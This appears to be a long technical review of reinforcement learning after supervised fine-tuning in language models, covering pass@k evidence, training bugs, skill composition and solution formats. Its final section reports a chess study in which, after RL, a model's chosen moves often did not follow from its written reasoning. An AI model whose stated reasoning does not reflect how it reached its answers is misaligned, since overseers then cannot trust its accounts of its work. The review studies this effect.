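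Yang and colleagues think the reward was near zero because the model could not produce valid tool calls or keep a multi-step interaction going. The model could also have run out of tokens. They call it a raw pre-trained model, but its name identifies it as a version already trained to reason, and the limit of 2,048 tokens per response is short for a reasoning model. The reward was 1 for finishing with only low-access tools, −1 for using a high-access tool too early, and 0.1 for most other outcomes, with a penalty of 0.0001 for each token beyond 1,280. A run that used all its tokens without finishing would earn about 0.1 − 0.08, or 0.02, before any other adjustment. In that case, SFT may have helped by teaching the model to reason more briefly. The comparison covers a single model, and its details don't show which explanation is right.

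### How software bugs made SFT look weak

A third option, besides skipping SFT or doing it first, is to mix SFT and RL signals during training, as Bansal and colleagues did with their averaged updates. By early 2026, several groups had reported that mixed methods beat SFT followed by RL. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that many of these papers had compared their methods with faulty SFT baselines.

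The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into smaller parts and adds up their gradients. When DeepSpeed kept the optimizer in the computer's main memory, only the first part's gradients reached the optimizer, so most of each batch had no effect on SFT.

The other bug made the software calculate the average loss incorrectly. Suppose one part of a batch has 100 response tokens with a mean loss of 1.0, and another has 900 with a mean loss of 0.5. The correct average is 0.55 per token. The faulty software averaged the two means and got 0.75, which gave each token in the small part nine times as much influence as a token in the large one.

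Fixing both bugs raised the average score after SFT from 48.3% to 54.0% on five mathematics benchmarks and one general test. The DeepSpeed bug accounted for most of the difference. A third baseline had used poor settings, including a learning rate ten times lower, and better settings raised its score by 5.5 points.

Limozin and colleagues then repeated the main comparison using about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average percentage scores across six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen and a smaller set for Llama.

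| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best published mixed method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

Even with 50 steps of RL instead of 500, SFT followed by RL beat the mixed methods in mathematics and used less computation. The one exception was a set of three science and general knowledge tests, where the best mixed method scored 62.5% with Qwen, compared with 59.9% for SFT followed by RL.

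The Llama results show why the order can matter. When RL came after SFT, the model received about 60% of the possible reward from the start. The mixed methods began near zero and improved slowly, because the model was still learning how to solve the problems and produced few correct answers for RL to reinforce.

This comparison included no model trained with RL alone, so it doesn't test whether one can skip SFT. It also doesn't rule out the averaging method of Bansal and colleagues, whose advantage was in pass@32. But it casts doubt on studies in which SFT did badly. The DeepSpeed bug couldn't have affected the results of Bansal and colleagues, who used a different library for SFT. The video study used DeepSpeed, so the bug could have contributed to its poor SFT scores if the optimizer was in main memory. The vision-language study by Yu and colleagues used a framework with the averaging bug,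 but that bug would have made SFT do worse, so it can't explain why SFT did well.

### What developers chose

A developer's recipe is weaker evidence than a comparison because it shows only that one approach worked well enough to release. Wang and colleagues complain that technical reports on recent models give few training details and rarely compare alternatives under controlled conditions.

The Allen Institute's main reasoning version of Olmo 3 had SFT before RL, while a separate research branch, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RL. The K2 Team left SFT until after RL for its largest model, but mid-training had already introduced the chat template.

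Other developers have also moved imitation later in training. Wang and colleagues report that Microsoft used it to combine several specialist models into MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft sampled responses from the specialists, filtered them, fine-tuned one model on the result, and finished with a light RL stage to improve safety and style and reduce needless refusals. DeepSeek had done something similar in the third stage of R1's training.

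On-policy distillation has become a common alternative. The student writes a response, and a teacher model supplies its probabilities for each token as the training signal. The student learns from text it produces itself, as in RL, but gets feedback on every token. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen3, MiMo-V2, GLM-5, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and DeepSeek-V4 all use some form of it. In DeepSeek-V4 it is the main way of merging specialist models, and in GLM-5 it is a final stage that restores abilities lost earlier.

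Unlike a cold start, these late stages combine what RL has already produced, so they don't show whether the specialists needed worked examples before RL.

Late SFT can also weaken skills the model already has. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on all four of their tasks in sequence and fine-tuned it on the specialists' successful runs. Its score on questions that require several searches rose from 25.0% to 38.0%, but its IF-Eval score fell from 84.8% to 53.6%. On-policy distillation raised the search score less, to 32.8%, but left IF-Eval nearly unchanged at 84.6%.

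*VideoAuto-R1* skips SFT, while *ACLArena* keeps it for search and *When Lower Privileges Suffice* keeps it for tool selection. Direct comparisons of RL with and without SFT support all three choices. *ACLArena* uses RL alone for mathematics, based on a judgement about what the base model could already do.

### The conditions that favour skipping SFT

Measuring how often the starting model solves the actual RL problems, in the required format and with a good prompt, resolves much of the disagreement. If it already solves a fair share of them, most groups of sampled answers contain both successes and failures, and SFT can add little to the training signal. If it almost never succeeds, the developer needs SFT, easier problems or more mid-training. The same model may therefore need a cold start for a shop task with fifteen tools but not for school mathematics. Bansal and colleagues found that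 a checkpoint's pass@k before RL generally tracked its score afterwards, so sampling a few dozen answers per problem is a useful first test that takes little compute.

SFT can still help a model that already has a high success rate, but the quality of the examples matters more. Training can disrupt habits that already work, and a strong model gains only if the examples contain something it can't yet do. The solutions by DeepSeek-R1 met that condition for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the video examples didn't for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A developer with a capable model and no source of good examples is better off going straight to RL. If the model is weak, even examples of modest quality may be worth having, because direct RL may achieve almost nothing.

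The role of overlap between SFT and RL questions is the least certain. Limozin and colleagues used the same problems for both stages, and RL still added 5 points for Qwen and 10 for Llama, so overlap does not stop RL from raising average accuracy. But it might stop RL from raising pass@k. One could test this by splitting a set of questions in half, doing SFT on one half, and then running RL on each half separately from the same checkpoint. If Bansal and colleagues are right, pass@32 should rise more when the RL questions are new.

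## Can reinforcement learning reach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows?

RL can raise pass@1 just by making a model's existing correct answers more common. Researchers disagree about whether it can also lead a model to solutions it would practically never have found by sampling. Results on ordinary mathematics and code mostly suggest that it doesn't, while some results on artificial tasks suggest that it does. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how far the training problems lie beyond what the starting model can do.

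### How base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the mathematics models came from *SimpleRL-Zoo*. The RL-trained models were well ahead with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

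They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Steps of RL | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
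| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the test improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by another 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. With 128 problems per step, the model had by then gone through its training problems about 29 times, so too much repetition may explain some of the drop in pass@256. Yue and colleagues also compared six RL algorithms, and three of them produced models with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the test problems. RL therefore doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but none of these runs expanded it much.

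In two comparisons, RL-trained models solved only one problem that their starting models had not. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a subset of LiveCodeBench, a different RL-trained model solved one new problem but failed on four that its starting model had solved.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model could already have written the RL-trained model's solutions. On two AIME problems, they found that these solutions had low perplexity under the base model, which means that the base model gave their tokens fairly high probabilities on average. But because perplexity averages over all tokens, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only about 1.4%. A solution could therefore have low perplexity even if it depends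 on a step that the base model would almost never take.

Distillation gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored well above the base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can supply new patterns of reasoning and that current RL methods don't. They suggest starting RL from a distilled model, which is what a cold start with a teacher's examples does.

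Other studies did find gains at large *k*. Zeng and colleagues had reported higher pass@k after RL for Mistral Small, a model that Yue and colleagues did not test. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) cites *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), in which prolonged RL improved performance on synthetic reasoning tasks where the base model was weak. Zhang and colleagues point out that the negative results come mostly from mathematics and code, which pre-training covers heavily, and the positive ones from synthetic tasks that it hardly covers.

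### What pass@k can and cannot show

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. It has about a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If RL raises the success rate to one in ten, success within 256 attempts becomes almost certain, although RL may only have multiplied the probability of an answer that the base model already gave. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that a higher chance of success within *k* attempts, even when *k* is large, doesn't prove that a model has found strategies outside its original distribution. The distinction may not matter to someone who just wants the problem solved.

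Chance can also make a problem look newly solvable. A model with a success rate of 1 in 256 on a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 37% of the time. If the same model tries again without further training, it will probably solve some of the problems it failed the first time. A count of newly solved problems therefore needs a control in which researchers sample the base model twice.

In mathematics, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest of those that remained. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model had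 one for four of six. They found similar proportions for the two models on hard GSM8K problems. Programming tests, where guessing rarely works, showed the same crossover. Luck therefore can't explain most of the base models' performance at large *k*.

The problems a model solves can also change a lot while its average stays the same. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during RL, both on validation problems and on a separate benchmark, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved, so overall pass@256 did not rise. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, likewise found that more questions lost all their verified successes than gained a first one.

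Results also depend on how researchers select the problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. "Wrong" meant that the model's single most probable response was wrong. When sampled, the base model already answered these problems correctly 23.5% of the time, and it solved every one within 64 attempts. This shows how much an ordinary accuracy score can understate a base model's ability, but it provides little evidence about problems that the model almost never solves.

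### Problems just beyond the pre-training range

The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody knows what the base models saw in pre-training. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by pre-training their own models, with 100 million parameters each, on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems. A program generated each problem from a graph of quantities and the arithmetic that connects them, then put it into words about zoo animals, schools or a film festival. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of operations it needs, so the baker's problem, with one multiplication and one subtraction, would count as two.

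The model wrote its solutions in a fixed style that defined one quantity at a time, so a program could check every step. A solution passed only if it included every required quantity, derived each from the right earlier ones, and reached the right values and final answer. The rollout that computed 7 × 12 as 74 and still arrived at 69 would fail. This check removes nearly all lucky guesses from pass@k.

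Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, the model solved nearly all of these, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

On problems within the pre-training range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, where the base model had almost no room to improve. This held whichever range of problems was used for RL. On harder problems, RL training on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42 points, and the gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations. Reward improved little when RL trained on problems within the pre-training range or directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations.

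The mixed-group calculation predicts the failure at 17 to 20 operations. The success at 15 to 20 operations after training on 11 to 14 is more informative because it clearly shows learning carrying over between problems. The problems with 15 to 20 operations would have given almost no signal by themselves, but practice at slightly longer chains helped the model with much longer ones.

The share of hard problems in pre-training also affected how much RL could add. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the RL problems at 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of pre-training problems near the top of the original range. A larger share led to better final models. But RL added the most, over 22 points of pass@128 on the hardest tests, when the share was only 20%. With a larger share, the base model could solve more of the problems before RL.

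### Moving RL towards harder problems

Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing RL problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and repeating the selection as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tested such a curriculum, which kept training near the limit of what the model could solve. The curriculum raised pass@256 above the base model's, while ordinary RL raised it slightly in some cases and lowered it in others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse* also raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, by restricting updates to its hardest group of training problems.

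Another approach changes the objective. Matrenok and colleagues worked out the best possible model when training rewards pass@k instead of pass@1, with the usual KL penalty. The solution has the same form as before, with each correct answer's probability multiplied by an exponential factor, but the penalty β becomes

β_eff = β / (*k* (1 − *p*\*)ᵏ⁻¹)

where *p*\* is the trained model's success rate on that prompt. When *p*\* is high, the denominator is tiny and the penalty is strong, so training stops pushing on problems that the model already solves reliably. When *p*\* is low, the penalty can be up to *k* times weaker than usual. With β at 0.145, which multiplies the odds of success by about 1,000 in ordinary training, the ideal success rates come out as follows:

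| Success rate before RL | After training for pass@1 | After training for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 27% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 19% |

A model with a 19% success rate on a problem solves it within eight attempts 82% of the time. The new objective therefore makes the model somewhat less reliable on easier problems but lets it solve a problem on which ordinary training would make almost no progress. However, the table assumes that training finds the optimum. Changing the objective eases the limit set by the KL penalty, but the model must still sample the one-in-a-million answer before any reward can strengthen it.

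### How much exposure does a new context need?

A model may also be able to solve a kind of problem in one setting but have had little training on it in another. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models on problems set in a zoo, with 2 to 20 operations, and at most a small share of problems set in a school, with only two. They then ran RL on an equal mix of zoo and school problems of every length. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, RL failed to teach the model to solve longer ones. At 1%, RL succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

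The models with 1% exposure had never seen a long school problem before RL. They had learned long chains of reasoning from the zoo problems and school vocabulary from the short school problems, and RL connected the two. Zhang and colleagues compared the structure of correct school solutions with that of the zoo solutions. The model mostly reproduced familiar structures on easier problems and produced more new ones on harder problems.

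The 1% figure is not a general threshold. In a related experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of pre-training but covered the full range from 2 to 20 operations. RL then substantially improved performance on school problems, even when all the RL problems were about zoos. A few examples covering the full range evidently helped more than the same share of short ones. Transfer also depended on the RL mix. For a model whose pre-training included 1% short school problems, RL with 1% or fewer school problems brought little transfer, but RL with 10% raised pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 points.

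### Mid-training and RL with the same compute

Zhang and colleagues also studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between mid-training and RL. Both stages used mainly problems with 11 to 14 operations. In mid-training, the model learned to predict worked solutions, while RL only rewarded the model's own attempts. They tested each stage alone and three mixtures, in which RL took 20%, 50% or 80% of the budget.

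The best split between the two stages depended on the number of operations in the problem. For problems with 11 to 14 operations, the mixture with 20% RL gave the highest pass@1. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, the mixture with 80% RL did best, and combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8%. The model apparently mastered problems in the training range faster by learning from worked solutions, while RL did more to extend its ability beyond that range.

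To compare costs, Zhang and colleagues convert RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens. A model with P parameters needs about 6P arithmetic operations to train on a token. In RL, generating a token takes 2P, computing its probability under the reference model takes another 2P, and the update takes 6P, for a total of 10P. Each rollout token therefore costs as much as 10/6, or 5/3, of a mid-training token:

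equivalent tokens = 5/3 × problems × rollouts per problem × tokens per rollout

The main text describes RL alone as 100 steps of 1,024 problems each, with six rollouts per problem and 2,048 tokens per rollout, including the prompt. That comes to about 2.1 billion equivalent tokens, while mid-training alone gets only 1 billion. A table of budgets in the appendix agrees with the formula and matches 1.05 billion tokens to 50 steps of RL. Either the main text misstates one of the settings or RL alone received about twice as much computation as mid-training alone.

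The discrepancy probably doesn't exaggerate the mixtures' 10.8% advantage over RL alone. If the mixtures had 2.1 billion tokens, they used the same amount of computation as RL alone, and if they had 1 billion, they did better with half as much. But the discrepancy does make the comparison with mid-training alone unreliable, because that model may have had too small a budget.

Results at larger budgets limit the case for mid-training more seriously. The mixture with 80% RL still had the highest pass@1 on the hardest problems, and it had the highest pass@128 on them at 4.2 billion tokens. From 8.4 billion tokens upwards, however, RL alone had the highest pass@128. With enough computation, RL without mid-training reached the widest range of hard problems, though it solved them less reliably than the mixture did.

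The formula also leaves out the cost of obtaining worked solutions, which Zhang and colleagues could generate with a program. A developer working on real mathematics would have to pay for people or a stronger model to write them. The formula also treats every rollout as having the maximum length, so it overstates the compute RL uses whenever responses are shorter.

### Learning to combine known skills

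RL may be able to produce a solution that the model has never written if the model already knows all its parts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with invented functions that transform strings of letters. The model first learned what each function does from its definition. Later prompts gave only the function's meaningless name, so the model had to rely on what it had learned. A 2025 blog post with the same title reproduces some of the prompts. In one, the model must find the output of func_2(func_16(x), 3) when x is "tiheass". To do this, it has to apply func_16 from memory and pass the result to func_2.

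RL on problems with one function did not teach the model to combine functions. When Yuan and colleagues added problems with two functions, accuracy rose sharply, including on deeper combinations not in the RL data. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to combined problems did not generalise in the same way. The benefit of RL also carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle that Gandhi and colleagues used, but only in a model that had already learned the basic skills for the puzzle.

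This experiment supports both sides of the dispute. As Yue and colleagues would expect, the starting model caught up with the RL-trained model on one-function problems as the number of attempts grew, and to a lesser extent on two-function problems. On problems with three or more functions, the RL-trained model kept a large lead even at high *k*. If the benchmark had consisted mostly of easy problems, RL would have appeared only to sharpen what the starting model could already do.

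Some apparent failures of RL to teach composition are consistent with these results, because the training problems never required composition. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models separately on each skill in a pair of mathematical skills. Accuracy on each skill often exceeded 69%, but the models mostly failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on individual skills prepared models poorly for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks improved the individual skills.

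*Select and Improve* (2026) reports results that conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions during RL, and it acknowledges this tension. It used chains of small algebra problems in which each result feeds into the next. A model that had seen two-part chains during SFT improved greatly when RL moved on to chains of three to five parts, but a model that had learned the same skills without any chains did not improve.

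The length of the shortest RL problems may explain the difference. Suppose a model always solves the individual parts but passes a result to the next part correctly only 5% of the time. It solves 5% of two-part problems, so 56% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a useful mix of successes and failures. On a five-part problem it must pass on four results, so it succeeds about once in 160,000 attempts. Yuan and colleagues included two-function problems in RL, whereas *Select and Improve* began with three-part problems. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving both models the same range of problem lengths.

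A short supervised stage can make up for the missing successes. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models on chains of four string functions. Supervised training on examples of combined functions raised accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%. With an easier set of functions, the figures were 48% and 61%. When RL was run without these examples, accuracy stayed below 3% in both cases, even with twice as many training tokens.

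Other results show that RL can sometimes work even when the starting model almost never succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models on families of programming problems that the starting model had failed in every one of many attempts. The reward stayed near zero for a long time, then rose abruptly until accuracy was almost perfect. Since GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts, some attempts must have scored better than others before the jump.

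The structure of a combination of skills also affects how easily a model learns it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented Countdown solutions as trees. After RL, their model could handle more numbers than in training and produce tree shapes it had not seen. It learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on trees deeper on the right. The number of steps alone is therefore an imperfect measure of how far a problem exceeds a model's current ability.

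### One problem in three regimes

Qu's *Primitives and Paths*, from November 2026, sorts these cases by two measurements taken before RL. One is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. The other is how well it carries out each step when the prompt supplies the previous result and names the operation. Qu uses them to define three regimes:

- **Amplification:** the model knows the steps and already produces some complete solutions.
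- **Composition-limited:** it knows the steps but rarely or never puts them together.
- **Acquisition-limited:** it lacks at least one of the steps.

Qu tested the idea with two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens digit from the sum. For example, if the instruction is to apply F, then G, then F to 48213, the correct sequence is 82134, 12134, 21341. The reward was 1 only if every intermediate string was right.

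A model that has learned only F can write 82134 but can't go further, because it hasn't learned what G does. It is acquisition-limited, and RL would have to teach it G through a reward that it never receives. A model that has learned both operations separately can turn 48213 into 82134 when asked for F, and 82134 into 12134 when asked for G. If it still can't answer the full instruction, it is composition-limited. Once it has also been trained on combined problems and gets this one right in some attempts, it is in the amplification regime, and RL can make correct attempts more common.

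The table gives Qwen3-1.7B's percentage scores on 150 new combined problems. Each version had the same RL, and the later scores are averages over three runs.

| Fine-tuning before RL | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 | 17.2 | 3.3 | 37.6 |
| F and G separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
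| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 100 |

In the third row, the model carried out both F and G almost perfectly, and the combined problems had only two to four operations. If it had applied the same skill at each step, it would have solved nearly all of them. Yet it solved none in 64 attempts per problem, and RL didn't change that. Qwen2.5-1.5B behaved the same way. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning on single operations also taught the models to stop after one. If so, they needed to learn to continue, which a hundred examples could teach.

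Gemma-3-1B was an exception. It too had learned F and G separately and solved none of the 150 test problems before RL, but afterwards its pass@1 was 47.6%. Qu then checked the training problems and found that, before RL, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of these once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, the test's 9,600 attempts would contain no successes about 64% of the time. The model could therefore already solve such problems, though too rarely for the test to detect, and these rare successes were enough for RL to build on. After RL, pass@64 was 50%, barely above pass@1, so Gemma solved about half of the problems almost every time and none of the rest in 64 attempts.

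These results strongly support measuring complete solutions, but they give less support to testing individual steps. The Qwen3 model in the second row scored zero when asked to apply G by itself, because it had been trained on G only inside combined problems. By that test it lacked a necessary step and should have been acquisition-limited, but RL raised its pass@1 from 0.3% to 17.2%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing individual steps predicts anything that measuring complete solutions doesn't.

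Testing the steps can still help a developer decide what to do about a model that never succeeds. Qu proposes giving the model the beginning of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If the model finishes the baker's problem when given "7 × 12 = 84", the difficulty is in starting or planning the solution, and examples of complete solutions should help. If it still fails, it may lack the skill for the remaining step and need mid-training or SFT on that skill.

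### From small models to large ones

The controlled experiments used models with between 100 million and a few billion parameters on tasks where a program can determine every correct step. In real mathematics, a theorem may have several proofs that use different techniques, and people can disagree about what counts as one step. Qu says this limits how well the three regimes apply to natural problems.

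The strict checking in Zhang and colleagues' experiments has a similar limitation. A solution had to contain every quantity in the reference solution, so a valid shortcut that left one out would count as wrong. Their results show that RL can extend a known procedure to longer problems, but not whether it would invent a better one. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) examines whether RL forms new higher-level strategies. It uses an artificial grammar with a known pre-training distribution, which is also a small setting with fixed rules.

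The 1% threshold is hard to apply to large models because it could refer to a share of the data or to an absolute amount. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 1% was 100 million tokens. In a pre-training run of 15 trillion tokens, 100 million tokens would be less than a thousandth of 1%, and 1% would be 150 billion tokens. Web text probably gives a large model enough exposure to most subjects if the absolute amount matters, but if the share matters, many specialised subjects fall below the threshold, and mid-training would be the obvious way to raise their share. An experiment could test which matters by varying the total amount of pre-training, keeping the number of relevant tokens fixed in one set of runs and their share fixed in another.

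Larger models may also apply more of what they learn on easy problems to hard ones, which would let RL move them further from their starting behaviour. The studies of larger models can't show whether this happens, because the models' pre-training data are unknown and the RL runs were often short. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and left open whether, with much more RL, the trained models would eventually overtake the base models at large *k*.

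What counts as "almost never" also depends on the size of the RL run. At Gemma's estimated success rate of one in 21,000, a small experiment can easily produce no successes, while a run as large as the one for Reflection's Beam model would produce nearly 5,000 if all its problems were that hard.

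## Does the starting data also settle how the model reasons?

The starting data has a large influence on how a model reasons after RL, because a reward that checks only the final answer is the same however the model reaches it. Two models can solve the same share of problems even if one writes Python and the other writes prose, or if one model's reasoning has little to do with its answer. In controlled experiments, RL usually settled on one of the styles in the starting data. It was harder to predict which one, and some habits disappeared when RL rewarded something else.

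### Three ways to write a solution

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pre-trained models from scratch so that they would know exactly what the models had read. The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Most of the training mixes contained general mathematical text and code, along with one or more of three sets of questions and answers:

- TinyGSM: 12.3 million problems, each solved by a Python function that GPT-3.5 wrote
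- OpenMathInstruct1: 1.8 million problems, solved by short programs between special tags
- OpenMathInstruct2: 14 million problems, solved in ordinary prose by a large Llama model

For the baker's problem, a TinyGSM solution would define a variable for the 7 × 12 rolls and return that number minus 15. An OpenMathInstruct2 solution would explain the same steps in sentences. These differences let Zhao and colleagues tell which dataset a response imitated. They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K questions, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer in any format. The grading software ran any programs the models wrote.

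A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets switched to writing almost only TinyGSM-style programs during the first pass through the questions, when accuracy also rose fastest. By the end of RL, the most common of 64 answers was right about 5 points more often than before, but pass@64 had fallen slightly. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model kept some prose solutions and reached a similar pass@1 without lowering pass@64. The gain in accuracy therefore did not require losing so much variety.

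RL also standardised details within a format. One model had trained only on TinyGSM, whose programs begin with a comment that repeats the question. During RL, it settled on one kind of quotation mark for that comment, although the choice can't affect the answer.

However, the models improved at more than formatting their answers. After RL on GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three sets scored 43.8% on the harder MATH-500, up from 33.4%.

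### Why the most accurate format doesn't always win

Models did not always converge on the format they used most before RL. One small model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but RL made it converge on TinyGSM. In most runs, the small models converged on the format that had the highest accuracy before RL.

There were two kinds of exception. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pre-training, the starting shares were similar. RL converged on OpenMathInstruct1 even though TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, and overall accuracy fell. The larger model trained on all three sets converged on prose, which was its rarest format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM, but it still finished with a higher score than the small model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at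 solving problems in prose.

The Price equation implies that if a model uses each of two formats at the same rate on every question, and their accuracies stay fixed, the more accurate format should spread even if it starts out less common. When it doesn't spread, at least one of these assumptions must fail.

The accuracies may change during training. Suppose programs are right 40% of the time and prose 30%, but early RL raises programs to 45% and prose to 50%. Prose is then more accurate, although a test before RL would have favoured programs.

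The averages can also be misleading if the model uses different formats for different questions. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of easy and hard questions:

| Questions | Share answered with programs | Programs correct | Prose correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Programs look 20 points better overall because the model uses them mostly on easy questions. On any given question, prose is 10 points better. PPO and GRPO evaluate responses question by question, so they would favour prose. Zhao and colleagues report each format's accuracy over the whole test set, which would hide such a pattern. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require tracking each format's accuracy on individual questions during RL.

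A format can spread even when the reward is unrelated to accuracy. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-toss rewards, the model used code more often in its answers.

The training algorithm also affects the result. With GRPO, one model seemed to be converging on prose, then switched to TinyGSM while its accuracy briefly collapsed. Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which samples many answers, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the base model on them. This produced only a mild preference for one format, perhaps because each round started again from the base model. Accuracy was lower than with PPO.

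### Chess moves that don't follow from the reasoning

A model can keep a familiar format while its reasoning becomes unrelated to its answer. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, studied this in chess, where an engine can grade every move. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two main datasets. In Best Move, the model sees a board and must immediately give the engine's preferred move. In Best Line, it must predict the next four to six moves, counting each side's moves separately, and then the resulting change in the engine's evaluation.

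Neither dataset contains explanations, so for the main runs the researchers mixed each one with other data, including reasoning written by Llama 4 Maverick, to make 60 million tokens. One model trained on each mix, and a third trained on the Best Move mix and then the Best Line mix. The researchers then trained all three with RL on about 16,000 chess problems, using Dr. GRPO without a KL penalty.

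The table shows each model before and after RL. Move quality is the chosen move's rank among the legal moves, scaled so that the best move scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Reasoning quality is the average of gpt-oss-120b's scores, from 1 to 10, for effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness (whether the final move agrees with the reasoning).

| Measure | Best Move | Best Line | Best Move, then Best Line |
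|---|---|---|---|
| Move quality | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.83 |
| Legal moves played | 55% → 98% | 52% → 93% | 54% → 98% |
| Best of five moves found | 29% → 60% | 28% → 57% | 31% → 62% |
| Worst of five moves found | 33% → 58% | 33% → 62% | 31% → 64% |
| Moves mentioned in reasoning that were legal | 48% → 83% | 48% → 88% | 47% → 90% |
| Reasoning quality | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 | 5.1 → 4.8 |

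Before RL, the Best Move and Best Line models had almost the same reasoning score, so the score did not predict how they would differ afterward. After RL, the Best Move model often chose moves unrelated to its reasoning. In one response it considered moving its king to f2, wrote vaguely about activating its rooks, and then answered with b2 to b3, a move it had not mentioned. The Best Line model's reasoning stayed largely faithful, and its reward rose more steadily during training.

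Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Best Move model may have been rationalising a move it had in effect already chosen. Fine-tuning had taught it to pick moves directly, and RL rewarded the move whether or not the reasoning led to it. The model trained to predict whole lines may have learned how a position develops, which is useful for reasoning in words.

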